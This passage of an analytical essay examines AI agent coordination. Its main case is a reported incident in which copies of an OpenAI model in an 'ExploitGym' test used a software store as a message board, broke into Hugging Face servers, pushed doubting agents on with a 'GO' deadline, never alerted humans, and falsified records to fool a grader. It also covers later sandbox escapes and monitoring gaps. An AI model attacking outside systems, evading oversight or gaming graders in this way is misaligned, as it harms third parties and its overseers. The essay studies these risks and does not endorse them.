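Some agents refused to take part. One saw what the others were doing at Hugging Face, judged it clearly unethical and left. Other agents objected only to particular tactics. When one asked whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, the manipulation of people to get around security. The veto seems to have come from the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

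The agents' doubts rarely lasted. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. It carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack. Many of them had probably stopped running by the time it began or arrived later. Most probably did not refuse to join, since nearly all the agents active when the attack began took part.

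No agent alerted a human. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

In the DeepMind experiment described earlier, by contrast, most of the agents that noticed cheating reported it. But they had a channel for complaints and a stake in stopping the cheats, whereas an agent in ExploitGym lost nothing if another agent passed. The chance that a copy will inform on the others therefore seems to depend heavily on the circumstances, so neither case provides a rate that would apply to a takeover plot.

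The agents successfully falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently always as small tests. They were trying to fool the automated grader, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. METR is less sure of this than it would like, because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had described the agents too favourably.

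### How it ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, including all the main coordinators still active. METR does not know why, but suspects some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them noticed they had lost access and decided to wait for it to return.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not link the incident to its own agents until 20 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Agents running a different internal model had contributed. They found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to the software store. Agents that shut down can thus leave a foothold for others that never worked with them.

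People at OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, according to OpenAI, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests. It believes its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already improved the system with the incident in mind.

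### What kind of coalition this was

The agents built a working organisation in a few days, although nobody had asked them to. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. This is good evidence for the earlier argument that speed and copying make coordination easier.

The incident is much weaker evidence about a coalition of rivals. Both models came from OpenAI, and nearly all the agents were copies of one of them. The agents had the same kind of assignment and no gains to divide. OpenAI had also trained the main model to work with other agents, and the company later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common as that training went on. Agents from another developer might have been less helpful to one another.

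The agents also came nowhere near a decisive or even a major advantage. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. The company shut them out within three days, and OpenAI says none of this improved their scores.

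OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability. When it later gave a model the instructions and software that customers use, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in tests. This is reassuring about any single agent, but a behaviour a hundred times rarer can still occur often if people run a hundred times as many agents.

METR's account also has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the inquiry and could redact the report, although METR says the report discloses any important omissions. The inquiry covered only events from 26 June to 13 July. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

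### Later incidents and a lawsuit

Financiarul, citing a Fortune article of 16 October, has since reported more than 100 incidents across leading developers in which agents left the environments meant to contain them. Some of the agents attacked outside organisations.

On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 cases public. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

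The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone stopped it.

METR notes that other companies' agents have also built improvised message boards, so the behavior is not limited to one model. But each of these groups consisted of agents from a single company, and there is no well-documented case of agents from rival developers working together to attack someone else.

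### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

Pricing software is a much less dramatic example, from an ordinary market where the programs sent each other no messages. German petrol stations must report their price changes to a public authority, so economists can follow prices across almost the whole country. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study automatic pricing software, which became widely available there in 2017.

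The economists had no list of the stations that used the software, so they identified likely users by abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to a rival. A station might have bought the software because its local market was already changing. To allow for this, they used adoption across each station's brand, which depends more on decisions at head office than on conditions in one town.

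Stations without a local competitor did not increase their margins. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software but stayed the same if only one did. Drivers' bills rose by far less than 28%, because the margin is only the part of the pump price left after taxes and the wholesale cost of fuel.

If the software had simply made stations more efficient, a single adopter should have gained as well. It seems more likely that the programs competed less hard with each other. The increase also took about a year to appear, which is consistent with programs slowly learning not to start price wars, as in the laboratory studies of pricing.

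Both stations thus gained at their customers' expense, and they could do so without a common manager or an agreement, as long as each owner wanted more profit. However, the economists could not look inside the programs and did not know whether rivals had bought from the same supplier. The advantage was also small and confined to one market. The owners kept the money and could switch the software off, and the competition authorities kept all their powers.

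### Moltbook

Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, appeared to attract a large number of agents, but some turned out to be people, whom the site was supposed to exclude. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) quotes one post that claimed knowledge of "50,000 ways to end civilization". He considers many of the exchanges authentic but does not estimate how many.

The security company Wiz found that the roughly 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook belonged to only about 17,000 people. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. The software behind many of the agents woke them at regular intervals, so they tended to post at a steady rhythm unless a person intervened. By this measure, about 15% of active agents looked autonomous and about 55% looked human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li traced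 none of the site's most famous episodes to a clearly autonomous agent.

The timing of the posts suggests that Moltbook's most alarming ones are poor evidence of what agents would say to each other in private. It cannot show who chose the words, since a person might tell an agent to post and let it decide what to say. The agents at OpenAI wrote mostly about their work but did far more damage than those on Moltbook.

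### How many agents, from how few developers

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many agents are running at any moment. OpenAI let METR disclose that it had launched tens of thousands for its July experiments, but withheld the exact number. Financiarul reports that developers run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and use other AI models to help supervise them. Moltbook's 1.5 million is the number of registered accounts, many of which may never have been active at the same time. These figures are far below the hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's scenario, but they cover only a few experiments and one website.

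The number of suppliers is easier to estimate. The investment firm Menlo Ventures reported in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a total of 88%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its figures measure spending rather than agents and give little information about companies that run free models on their own computers. Still, they suggest that most agents in business use are built on a few families of models, so a fault in one model could appear in many agents at once.

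The same concentration makes some agents easier to stop. On 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with the models derived from it. It could do this because it controlled the weights. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the copies other people run.
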